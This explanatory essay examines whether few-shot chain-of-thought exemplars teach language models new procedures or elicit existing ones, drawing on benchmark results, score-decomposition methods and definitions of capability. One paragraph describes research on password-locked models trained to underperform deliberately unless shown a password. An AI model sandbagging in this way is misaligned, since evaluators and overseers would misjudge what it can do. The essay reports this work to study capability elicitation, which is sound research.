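# Do few-shot chain-of-thought prompts teach a model a procedure or elicit one it already has?

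## What a chain-of-thought prompt is, and the two accounts of why it works

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt shows a language model a handful of solved problems, each with its reasoning written out, followed by a new problem to solve. A team at Google described the technique in January 2022, and it soon became common for arithmetic, logic puzzles and other tasks that take several steps. It often raises accuracy a great deal, and researchers disagree about why. The solved problems may teach the model a method it didn't have, or they may only trigger one it had already learned in training, which some other prompt could have triggered just as well.

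### From prompt to answer

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts human-written text well. When a user submits a prompt, the system picks a next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model therefore receives instructions, questions and solved examples in the same form, as text to continue.

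This also explains why writing out steps could help. A model that has to settle the answer in the first token of its reply has only one pass through its network to work it out. If it writes intermediate results first, each one becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) compares this to the scratch paper a person uses before committing to an answer.

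In-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from material in the prompt, without a change to the model's weights. The change lasts only while that material is in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, made the practice widely known. It showed that a large model could perform many tasks after a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.

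*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a word problem. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? The problem and its answer form an exemplar, a solved problem placed in the prompt before the question the model has to answer. A plain exemplar gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought exemplar puts a rationale between the question and the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when given the plain exemplar, but with the rationale included it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

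Answer-only prompting asks for the answer with no rationale, with or without exemplars. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting supplies a few exemplars that include rationales. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting supplies no exemplars and asks the model to reason in steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced it later in 2022, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, with the sentence "Let's think step by step". One of their examples asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has if he has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. GPT-3 answered 8 under answer-only prompting, with or without an exemplar, and 4, the correct answer, under both kinds of chain-of-thought prompting.

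Exemplars also affect how the model presents its answer. Each one ends in a fixed phrase containing the answer, and the model tends to end its own reply the same way, so a scoring program can find the answer. Without exemplars, Kojima and colleagues had to send the model's reasoning back to it with a second prompt that asked for only the final answer.

### The 2022 result and what has changed since

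Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model solved 18% of the problems with answer-only exemplars and 57% with eight chain-of-thought exemplars. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model trained further on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. Wei and colleagues wrote the eight exemplars by hand, without tuning them, and used the same eight on three other arithmetic benchmarks.

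The gain depended heavily on the model. An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a PaLM with 8 billion weights scored 4.9% on GSM8K with answer-only exemplars and 4.1% with rationales added. The same rationales roughly tripled a larger model's score, so any account of the effect has to explain what the larger model contributed. The gain also depended on the problem, since even the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without rationales on word problems that need a single operation.

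These figures are now out of date. Developers fine-tune models for chain of thought, and the model size at which the technique starts to work keeps falling, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the older behaviour, which was brittle and sensitive to the prompt, with that of models trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason at length. These models produce chains of reasoning whatever the style of the prompt.

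Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that exemplars with rationales brought strong Qwen2.5 models no real improvement over zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, on either GSM8K or the harder MATH collection. A scoring fault had hidden this. Common evaluation software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without exemplars often put the answer in a box and then, presumably, kept writing. The software therefore marked correct replies wrong, which made exemplars seem to improve reasoning when they had mostly improved the layout of the reply.

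By contrast, weaker and older models such as LLaMA2-7B did clearly better with exemplars, even after Cheng and colleagues had repaired the scoring. They suppose that the rationales supplied steps these models struggle to produce unaided. That may well be true, but a model could struggle either because it lacks a method or because it has one and rarely uses it.

### Teaching and elicitation

A procedure here is a sequence of steps that solves every problem of a given kind, as column addition does for sums of any length. On the teaching account, the examples in the prompt give the model a procedure it could not otherwise have used. On the elicitation account, they only lead the model to use a procedure it acquired in training.

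The two accounts predict different results when the exemplars are altered or removed. If the exemplars teach the model the procedure, removing them should lower accuracy to whatever the model manages alone, however the request is worded. If they cue a procedure the model already has, a different cue should work about as well, and one sentence asking for steps might be enough.

A corrupted exemplar has a rationale that is wrong, irrelevant or disordered, but is otherwise intact. A model that learns its procedure from the rationale should follow the bad procedure and give bad answers, but one that uses the rationale only as a cue to reason in steps should do almost as well as it does with intact exemplars, provided the corrupted rationale still looks like reasoning.

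The two accounts differ most clearly on a method that was absent from the model's training data. The teaching account predicts that the model will succeed, ideally even on problems longer than any in the prompt, while the elicitation account predicts that it will fail or fall back on the most similar method from training. But when a model is trained on a large share of the public web, it is hard to be sure that a given method was absent. Testing the model without exemplars also has a weakness, because a drop in accuracy could mean either that the exemplars taught the model something or that the cue that replaced them was a poor one.

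Wei and colleagues use the language of both accounts. They put "elicits" in their title, and in their discussion they describe chain-of-thought prompting as a simple mechanism for eliciting multi-step reasoning. But in the introduction they write that the work underscores how large models "can learn via a few examples", and that they want to "endow" models with the ability to generate a chain of thought. They come closest to the teaching account when discussing their symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. They call these toy tasks because "perfect solution structures are already provided" in the exemplars, so the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols.

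Whether a chain-of-thought prompt teaches a procedure or elicits one may depend on the task. A model trained on the web has surely seen many word problems and probably far fewer exercises on the last letters of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already allowed for such variation. It describes a spectrum, where at one end GPT-3 might learn a task from scratch by reading the examples, and at the other it might recognise a task from training.

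Kojima and colleagues pointed out that Wei and colleagues reported no score without exemplars, which is the comparison most relevant to choosing between the two accounts. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise from 18% to 57% a request for reasoning alone would have produced. Wei and colleagues did test some altered prompts. One that put the rationale after the answer failed, and they concluded that the steps do more than activate knowledge.

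### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order

A third view, between these two accounts, is that exemplars select skills the model already has and show how to combine them. For example, a model could be able to find the last letter of a word and to join letters, but never have done the two in that order. It would then have learned the steps in training and would take their order from the prompt.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, gave this view a mathematical form. They suppose that behind every training document lies a hidden task θ, drawn from a set Θ, which governs how the text continues. A problem of L steps calls for a sequence of such tasks, (θ₁, …, θ_L), and that sequence may never have occurred in training although every member of it did. Given m exemplars with rationales, the model has to infer which sequence the prompt writer had in mind.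 The part of the error that comes from inferring the wrong one shrinks roughly as

a^(mK),

where a reflects how ambiguous each written step is (the result needs it to be below one) and K is a number of steps such that any two candidate sequences differ in more than K places. For exemplars without rationales the exponent is only m. To see how much that matters, let a be 0.5, with eight exemplars and K = 3. The term is then 0.5²⁴, or about 0.00000006, against 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. In this picture a rationale is valuable because every step in it is a further clue to what the writer wants.

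The theorem is weak evidence about actual models. It assumes that training covered every step, which a supporter of the teaching account would dispute for a new method. It also concerns a one-layer network that would be too wide to build, because its width grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length.

Experiments have given less support to the idea that models combine skills from a prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open-source models examples of simple tasks, then tested them on a task that combined those simple tasks. The examples could make performance worse. Even when the examples included rationales, the models generally had trouble recognising which skills to use and putting them together. Performance improved with a method that matched examples to the corresponding steps of the combined task. If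 models do combine skills from a prompt, they seem to need a lot of help matching examples to steps.

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gives more support to the teaching account. It reports that with enough exemplars, a model's decisions depend more on the prompt and less on what the model learned in pretraining, and that misleading exemplars make its behaviour unstable. The experiments cover only a few datasets, mostly in mathematics. A model that relies heavily on exemplars also may not be learning a procedure from them, since it could be using them only to decide which of its existing methods to apply.

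### Exemplars as a way of locating a task

The first clear argument for elicitation came a year before the Google paper. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples in a prompt mainly perform "task location", meaning they indicate which of the many tasks the model learned in training the user wants, and what the reply should look like. GPT-3 scored better the more examples a prompt contained, and they thought the usual explanation, that it learned the task from them on the spot, was often wrong. A few pairs of sentences cannot teach French, so if GPT-3 translates French after reading them, its vocabulary and grammar must come almost entirely from its weights. If so, a prompt that makes the task clear should work without examples.

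They tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two sizes of GPT-3. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference translation. Their simplest prompt was "French: [sentence]" with "English:" on the next line. In another, they wrote that a masterful translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly.

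| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, as Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare colon format | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare colon format | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare colon format | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published scores | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

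Curie scored 33.3 with the bare prompt and no examples, but 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the bare prompt made almost no difference, and a single example made the results worse. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the output that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of a continuing text. They also found that when OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, it often failed completely, with GPT-3 writing another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of translating. This is good evidence for their thesis, because failing to attempt a task doesn't show that a model lacks the skill.

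The full results are more mixed. Babbage did worse with the bare prompt than with ten examples in OpenAI's format, but better than either with the masterful translator prompt. OpenAI's published scores for 64 examples are higher than any Reynolds and McDonell obtained. They could not run 64 examples through their interface, and they could only infer which published model corresponded to which of theirs. They expected the gap between the scores for no examples and for 64 to narrow after excluding replies in which GPT-3 had not attempted a translation, but they did not calculate this. They say limited time and money restricted them to a single illustrative task.

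Even a cleaner result on translation would not settle the question for multi-step reasoning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already granted that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, so there was hardly a teaching account to refute on this task. A prompt is too short to teach French, but one exemplar with a good rationale can lay out the whole method for joining last letters or for column addition. The translation examples were also sentence pairs with no intermediate steps, so the experiment did not test the rationales that define a chain-of-thought prompt. The failures differed too, since GPT-3 often did not begin to translate, whereas the model given the cafeteria question tried to answer it and got the sum wrong.

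Reynolds and McDonell extended their argument to reasoning. GPT-3, they wrote, "already knows many procedures" for working through problems, and the prompt need only signal that it should use them. In one example, they asked GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x, and added the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". GPT-3 wrote out steps and arrived at 27, but the right answer is 81. The added line elicited reasoning in steps but not a correct procedure, so evidence that a prompt can elicit steps is not yet evidence that it can elicit a correct procedure.

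### Whose ability a score measures

The two accounts lead to different interpretations of benchmark scores. Wei and colleagues concluded from their results that answer-only prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the elicitation account is right, a tester who leaves out the exemplars underrates the model, and 57% is a better measure of PaLM's ability than 18%. If the exemplars taught PaLM part of what it needed, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the rationales. A user who doesn't know how to solve the problem, and so can't write rationales, should then expect a lower score.

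Reynolds and McDonell proposed that benchmarks report each score twice, once over all replies and once excluding those in which the model never attempted the task. This would distinguish prompts that fail to convey the task from models that fail at it, but it would not show how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the prompt writer's skill.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* shows how much a model's performance can depend on who writes the prompt. Three of its co-authors independently wrote rationales for the same exemplars. On a coin-flip task, Google's LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one co-author's rationales and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% with answer-only exemplars. In a preliminary experiment, the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, despite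 their best attempts, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without that third prompt, the team could reasonably have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

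## How to separate what the prompt supplies from what the model already has

Unlike a bare question, a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to reason before answering, shows the layout of a reply, and contains correct solutions to similar problems. A test that compares only the full prompt with the bare question measures the combined effect of these differences. To separate their effects, a tester also needs to run the same model on the same problems with prompts that have only some of these features.

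### Four scores and the differences between them

A reasonable start is to test the model under four conditions. Each symbol below is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly under that condition, and k is the number of exemplars.

| Symbol | Exemplars in the prompt | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | none | the answer only |
| T0 | none | reasoning, then the answer |
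| Ck | k corrupted exemplars | reasoning, then the answer |
| Tk | k valid exemplars | reasoning, then the answer |

The total gain, Tk − D0, then splits into three differences:

Tk − D0 = (T0 − D0) + (Ck − T0) + (Tk − Ck)

The equation always holds because T0 and Ck cancel out. The first difference estimates the gain from reasoning at all. The second estimates the gain from format and style, since a corrupted exemplar still shows how long a solution is, what kind of sentences it uses and where the answer goes. The third estimates the gain from correct content, which is ideally the only thing that distinguishes valid exemplars from corrupted ones.

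In an invented example, a model scores 20% at D0, 55% at T0, 60% at Ck and 68% at Tk. The gain of 48 points splits into 35 from reasoning, 5 from format and style, and 8 from correct content. Someone who knew only the first and last scores might credit the exemplars with all 48 points, although the model gains 35 of them without seeing an exemplar.

Those 35 points are good evidence for elicitation, because the T0 prompt contains no method, so the model must already have had one. The 8 points are harder to interpret, because the correct rationales may have taught the model a method, or they may have been better cues than the corrupted ones for which of several known methods to use. Some of the 5 points for format could also come from teaching, if the corruption left part of the method intact.

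A term this small could also be noise. With 100 test problems and independent runs, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 68% is nearly 7 points. With 1,000 problems, it is about 2 points.

### Why the split is not unique

The size of each term depends on whether the tester adds reasoning or exemplars first. Suppose the tester also gives the invented model k exemplars with answers but no rationales (call this condition Dk), and it scores 40%. On the route from D0 to T0 to Tk, reasoning adds 35 points and the exemplars then add 13. On the route from D0 to Dk to Tk, the exemplars add 20 points and reasoning then adds 28. The routes differ by 7 points because the model can solve some problems with either reasoning or exemplars, and those problems count toward whichever is added first. Averaging the routes gives 31.5 points for reasoning and 16.5 for exemplars, but hides this overlap.

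Published splits don't all use the same order. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) adds content first, then format. On 43 tasks, the pass rate of an agent (a model that operates software) was 9.3 points higher with a plain log of demonstrated actions than with none. Grouping the actions under labelled subgoals added another 4.7 points, which is only two tasks. The paper attributes the first gain to content and the second to format, but starting with a well-formatted demonstration that had nothing useful in it might have divided the 14 points differently.

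The kind of corruption can matter even more. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, corrupted GSM8K rationales in several ways. Based on their scores, the content term is 9.0 points if Ck uses invalid reasoning, 25.4 if it uses disordered steps, and 37.5 if it uses rationales unrelated to their questions. No corruption is neutral, so none of these can be singled out as the right figure.

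The content term can also change with the number of exemplars. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted exemplars by keeping every question and answer but replacing all the rationales with the first one. On geometry problems with 16 exemplars, valid rationales gave Qwen3-8B no advantage over the repeated one and gave Qwen3-14B slightly worse scores. With 128 exemplars, valid rationales were ahead by 1.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Chung and colleagues call this direct evidence that models absorb procedures from the prompt. The evidence is fairly weak, because they also found that accuracy on reasoning tasks varies more with exemplar order as the number of exemplars grows, and gaps this small might disappear if the exemplars were reordered.

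A deeper problem is that corrupting the content can mislead the model as well as remove information. The equation treats Ck as the score for a valid prompt with its useful content removed, but a wrong rationale may push the model towards a wrong method it would not otherwise have used. In the invented example, if a more misleading corruption lowered Ck to 45%, the format term would become −10 and the content term 23, even though the valid exemplars would be as useful as before.

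Examples of the wrong rule can hurt a model more than having no examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) tests models trained to infer an unstated rule from examples made of images and answers. Removing the examples lowered their scores by 42 to 63 points. For models trained with the paper's own method, examples of a different rule lowered scores the most, because the models followed the rule those examples showed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures performance on each task with no help, with correct answers to the subtasks it depends on, and with false ones. False answers can leave a model below or above its unaided score, so that score has to be measured to know which happened. T0 provides this baseline in the four-condition scheme, so a study that reports only Tk and Ck can't show whether a gap between them comes from good exemplars or harmful ones.

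Even a stable average can hide movement in both directions. An 8-point content term could mean that 8 problems in 100 went from wrong to right, or that 20 did while 12 others went from right to wrong. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, followed each item from the prompt without exemplars to the prompt with them. They sorted replies into those outside the permitted set of labels, those with a permitted label in a form the scoring program could not read, and those it could read. Their measure of real improvement in judgement, which they call discrimination, uses only items with readable replies in both conditions:

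(wrong to right − right to wrong) / all items

In one study, four models received five exemplars each, without rationales, on nine classification datasets. Much of the gain came from replies that became readable or began to use one of the permitted labels. The gain from better discrimination between labels was small and unstable, and about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Classification needs little reasoning, so these proportions may not hold for chain-of-thought prompts, but the same method of dividing up the gain would work there too.

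### Controls that the equation leaves out

The four scores can't show whether the model learned a method from the exemplars. Several further tests help with that.

One control is to use exemplars that solve a different task. They have the same format and sound reasoning, but don't contain the method the test problem needs. If they help as much as exemplars of the same task, the benefit probably comes from a general cue to reason in steps. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, using full derivations from other tasks in the same scientific field. An advantage over corrupting the exemplars is that nothing in the prompt is false. But a neighbouring task may share some steps with the tested one, and a model may still apply the exemplars' method to the test problem, as the models in *Watch and Learn* did.

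Exemplars with answers but no method test whether the answers alone are enough. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models attempt a computational problem, then gave them either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code, and tested them on a new input that needed the same computation. Among problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it got 56.5% right with no teaching, 73.9% after seeing only an answer and 95.7% after also seeing the method. The answer alone therefore added about 17 points, and the method added about 22 more. Without the answer-only condition, the full 39-point gain would have appeared to come from the method.

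Exemplar answers can be informative even when they are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) compared exemplars given random labels from the correct set with exemplars given random English words as labels. Models that predict the label from the text scored 5 to 16 points lower with the random words. Neither kind of exemplar showed which label belonged to which text, so the difference came from showing the possible answers. Cheng and colleagues removed even more in one of their GSM8K tests, replacing each question and its solution with "xxx" and keeping only the closing phrase that introduces the answer. Any benefit from such a prompt has to come from its layout.

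Researchers can test for learning more directly by inventing a rule that could not have been in the training data. Jang and colleagues tested a model on six such numerical functions, giving it up to 20 examples of inputs and outputs. Without examples, the model scored at most 2%. With five, it scored 100% on the one function whose answer depended on something directly visible in the input, so it clearly learned that rule from the prompt. On the other five functions, which required it to work out a hidden quantity first, it averaged about 15% even with 20 examples. These failures are weaker evidence about chain-of-thought prompts, because the examples had no rationales and the model might have succeeded if they had spelled out the method.

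Inventing a task guarantees that its content is new to the model, but the researcher still has to argue that the procedure is new. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a task on a network of points and links, which the prompt conveys through random walks from point to point. Accuracy fell when the exemplars lacked the walks, fell further when they had the walks but random answers, and was lowest when they had walks and no instructions. The model had to get the network from the prompt, but its ability to follow links from one point to the next may well have come from training.

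The last control is to sample the model's unaided answers many times and look for the method. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a method missing from one reply may appear in another. If the model uses the method with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of missing the method, and getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 attempts. The tester should read the reasoning as well as the answers, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

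A model may have a method in its weights that never appears in its outputs. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Someone who sampled such a model without the password could collect many poor answers and wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability. Ordinary models aren't deliberately locked, but they may have abilities that appear only with a particular phrasing that nobody has tried.

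### What it means for a model to already have a method

These controls can lead to different conclusions about the same model because "already has" can mean at least three things. The model might use the method in its normal answer to a bare question. It might use it in some samples but not reliably. Or it might never use it unaided but follow it once someone names it, for example when told to "use long division" with no explanation of how. The invented models below show how the conclusion depends on which meaning is used.

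| How often the model uses the method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bare question | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| When the prompt names the method | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| With worked exemplars | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All three models get the same score with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, but whether the exemplars taught them the method depends on what counts as already having it. If a model must produce the method reliably without being prompted, none of the three had it, and the exemplars taught it to all of them. If producing it in some unprompted samples is enough, Model A already had it. If following it when asked by name is enough, Model B already had it too, and must have learned in training what the name refers to. Only Model C lacked the method under every definition, so it best supports the view that the exemplars teach a procedure.

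Producing the method in some samples is too weak a standard for already having it, unless the standard includes a threshold. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that picks every token at random from its whole vocabulary. It has some chance of writing any correct solution, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold below which success is practically impossible and another above which it is reliable. Model A would fall between them. Exemplars that took it from 3% to 95% would be valuable for making a rare behaviour reliable, but they wouldn't have supplied a method the model lacked entirely.

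The definition also has to limit what the prompt may contain. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening in the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. If any prompt counts, anything a model can do with exemplars was already latent, and the claim that exemplars teach is false by definition. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself provide the capability. In their example of translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

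By that test, only some chain-of-thought exemplars are reasonable. A rationale for joining the last letters of words lays out the whole procedure, so it resembles the dictionary. Eight solved word problems don't show which operations a ninth needs, so they are closer to the translator prompt. Success on the letter task is therefore weaker evidence of what the model had before it read the prompt than success on the word problems. The line between the two cases isn't sharp, though, because a nearly capable model may need only a one-sentence hint.

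Harding and Sharadin propose a different refinement, on which a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt to do it. This sets aside replies in which the model was doing something else, much like the double score that Reynolds and McDonell suggested, and also excludes lucky matches. If a prompt tells a model to reply 57 to everything, its reply of 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" doesn't show that it can add. But Harding and Sharadin count the prompt among the background conditions, and they regard few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts as ways of bringing out a capability that stays the same. Applying their account to Model C would therefore assume an answer to the question at issue, namely that the prompt elicits a procedure rather than teaching one.

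A definition must also account for the view that exemplars show a model how to combine skills it already has. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) also supports this view on theoretical grounds. If having the component skills counted as having the procedure, a model would already have almost any algorithm, because algorithms break down into comparisons, copies and small sums.

Which definition to use depends on the purpose. Someone looking for dangerous abilities should care about even weak signs of a method, because another person may find the prompt that brings it out. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for work they can't do themselves should care about what it does without being told which method to use, because if they can't name the method, Model B is no more useful to them than Model C.

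### Other reasons for a score to change

All of these comparisons assume that a score measures how often the model solves the problem. But the scoring program can mark correct replies wrong, as earlier software did with the GSM8K replies because of their layout. In the invented example, suppose this error lowers the score by 5 points at T0, where no exemplar shows the expected layout. The true T0 is then 60%, and the split becomes 40, 0 and 8. The apparent gain from format and style came from the program recognizing more of the correct replies. Long and colleagues describe earlier studies that looked for a label only at the start of the reply and missed correct labels that came later. A person can catch such errors by reading a sample of the replies marked wrong in each condition.

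Test items that the model saw in training cause a different error. If the model remembers the answer, it may be right under every prompt, which shrinks all three terms towards zero. A prompt in the style of the original benchmark could also help it recall a stored answer, which would look like a benefit from the exemplars. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They propose varying the problem. A model that really adds 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when "plus" replaces the plus sign. *AHABENCH* goes further by generating new versions of its problems, so remembering the published answers doesn't help.

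Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for differences. If a model gets 97% at T0, no exemplar can add more than 3 points. Jang and colleagues found that 14 of 60 scientific tasks scored 100% both with and without examples. Leaving out those tasks increased the loss that examples caused in economics from 15.7 to 18.8 points. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came. Three of the seven models in *AHABENCH* solved none of its 50 single-step problems after seeing only an answer. But the benchmark counts an attempt that runs out of time as wrong, so a model could score zero even if its programs were correct but too slow.

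Finally, a model can have the right method and still fail to carry it out. Jang and colleagues used another model to check the scientific law and the numbers separately. Without examples, GPT-5.2 used the right law with wrong numbers in 44% of its geoscience trials, and a score based on final answers would count all of these as failures. Even when given an explanation and working code for the same computation, Kimi K2 Thinking solved only 36% of the single-step problems in *AHABENCH*.

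Small slips matter more as solutions get longer. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get all ten steps of a solution right about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it will do so about 35% of the time. Exemplars that only reduced slips by making the model's working neater could triple its score without teaching it any method. To check for this, a tester can grade the steps separately, or use numbers so small that the arithmetic rarely goes wrong.

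## Getting step-by-step reasoning without worked examples

If exemplars only cue a model to reason, other cues should work too. Researchers have found several that need no human-written solution: a single sentence in the prompt, a different first word for the reply, exemplars the model writes itself, and a direct change to the network's internal activity.

### One sentence in place of eight exemplars

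Kojima and colleagues made the comparison that the original Google paper lacked. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of word problems that take several operations. They used the eight exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written.

| Prompt | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
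| No exemplars, answer only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight exemplars, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two exemplars with rationales | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight exemplars with rationales | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding the sentence to the bare question raised accuracy on MultiArith by 61 points, and using eight worked examples instead raised it 14 points further. On GSM8K, the differences were 30 and 8 points. On both benchmarks, the sentence alone produced about four fifths of the gain that the worked examples did.

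The same paper helps to explain PaLM 540B's rise from 18% to 57% on GSM8K. With the sentence and no exemplars, PaLM scored 43%, which covers 25 of those 39 points. The exemplars' advantage of 14 points shrank to 4 with self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning for each problem and takes the most common answer. PaLM then scored 70% using the sentence and 74% using exemplars. Voting mostly cancels out slips and adds no method to the prompt, so the exemplars probably helped in large part by making the model more reliable, though they could also have taught it a method.

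Results on joining last letters, the task where an exemplar lays out the whole procedure, are harder to reconcile with the teaching account. Text-davinci-002 joined the last letters of four words correctly 0.2% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 57.6% of the time when the prompt added "Let's think step by step" without any worked examples. A high score with exemplars on this task therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the procedure from them.

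Some of the gains are smaller than they look. On a coin-flip task, where the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up, the sentence raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so a score of 12.8% suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the answer, accuracy was 53.8% without the sentence and 87.8% with it, so the gain shrank from 79 points to 34. The sentence did not help on questions of everyday knowledge, and accuracy on one such set, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

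### Reasoning that depends on the first word

"Let's think step by step" is still a hint from someone who knows the problem calls for reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) removed the hint and gave the model only the question, in the format "Q: [question] A:".

Wang and Zhou changed decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. They instead started a reply with each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there, which gave ten replies to each question. In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16 glasses. PaLM-2 Large's greedy reply was $60. Its reply from the tenth most probable first token began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

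The next task is to pick out the good reply without knowing the answer. Wang and Zhou noticed that models are more confident of an answer when they have reasoned their way to it. For an answer of n tokens, they defined confidence as

Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable token at each position in the answer. The greedy answer to the glasses problem had a confidence of 0.029, and the reasoned one had 0.994. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 questions in GSM8K by hand and found that the most confident of the ten replies contained reasoning 88% of the time.

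Choosing replies this way raised PaLM-2 Large's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 67.8%. Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. The method also worked on a question that models usually answer no better than chance, whether a given celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Some of PaLM-2 Large's replies stated the year before judging whether it was even or odd, and the method raised its accuracy from 57% to 95%.

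This is better evidence for elicitation than the sentence provides, because the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. It also shows that repeated sampling can miss a method the model has. When Wang and Zhou sampled ten replies in the ordinary way and took a vote, PaLM-2 Large scored only 40.6%. The model gave such high probability to opening with an answer that random sampling rarely produced any other opening.

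However, a model left alone would seldom start a reply with the tenth most probable token. The reasoning was available, but people had to design a selection rule to find it. Wang and Zhou set out to show that models can reason unprompted, but they also report that such reasoning paths are less common on complex, highly synthetic tasks. On those tasks, they say, exemplars play a "teaching" role, and models mostly imitate the form of the solutions they see.

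### Exemplars that the model writes itself

Analogical prompting keeps the exemplars but has the model write them. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) told models to recall a few relevant problems, explain their solutions and then solve the problem at hand, all in one reply. In one test problem, a crew of six shares three fish and three steak meals at random, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. It then solved the meal problem the same way, calculating 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

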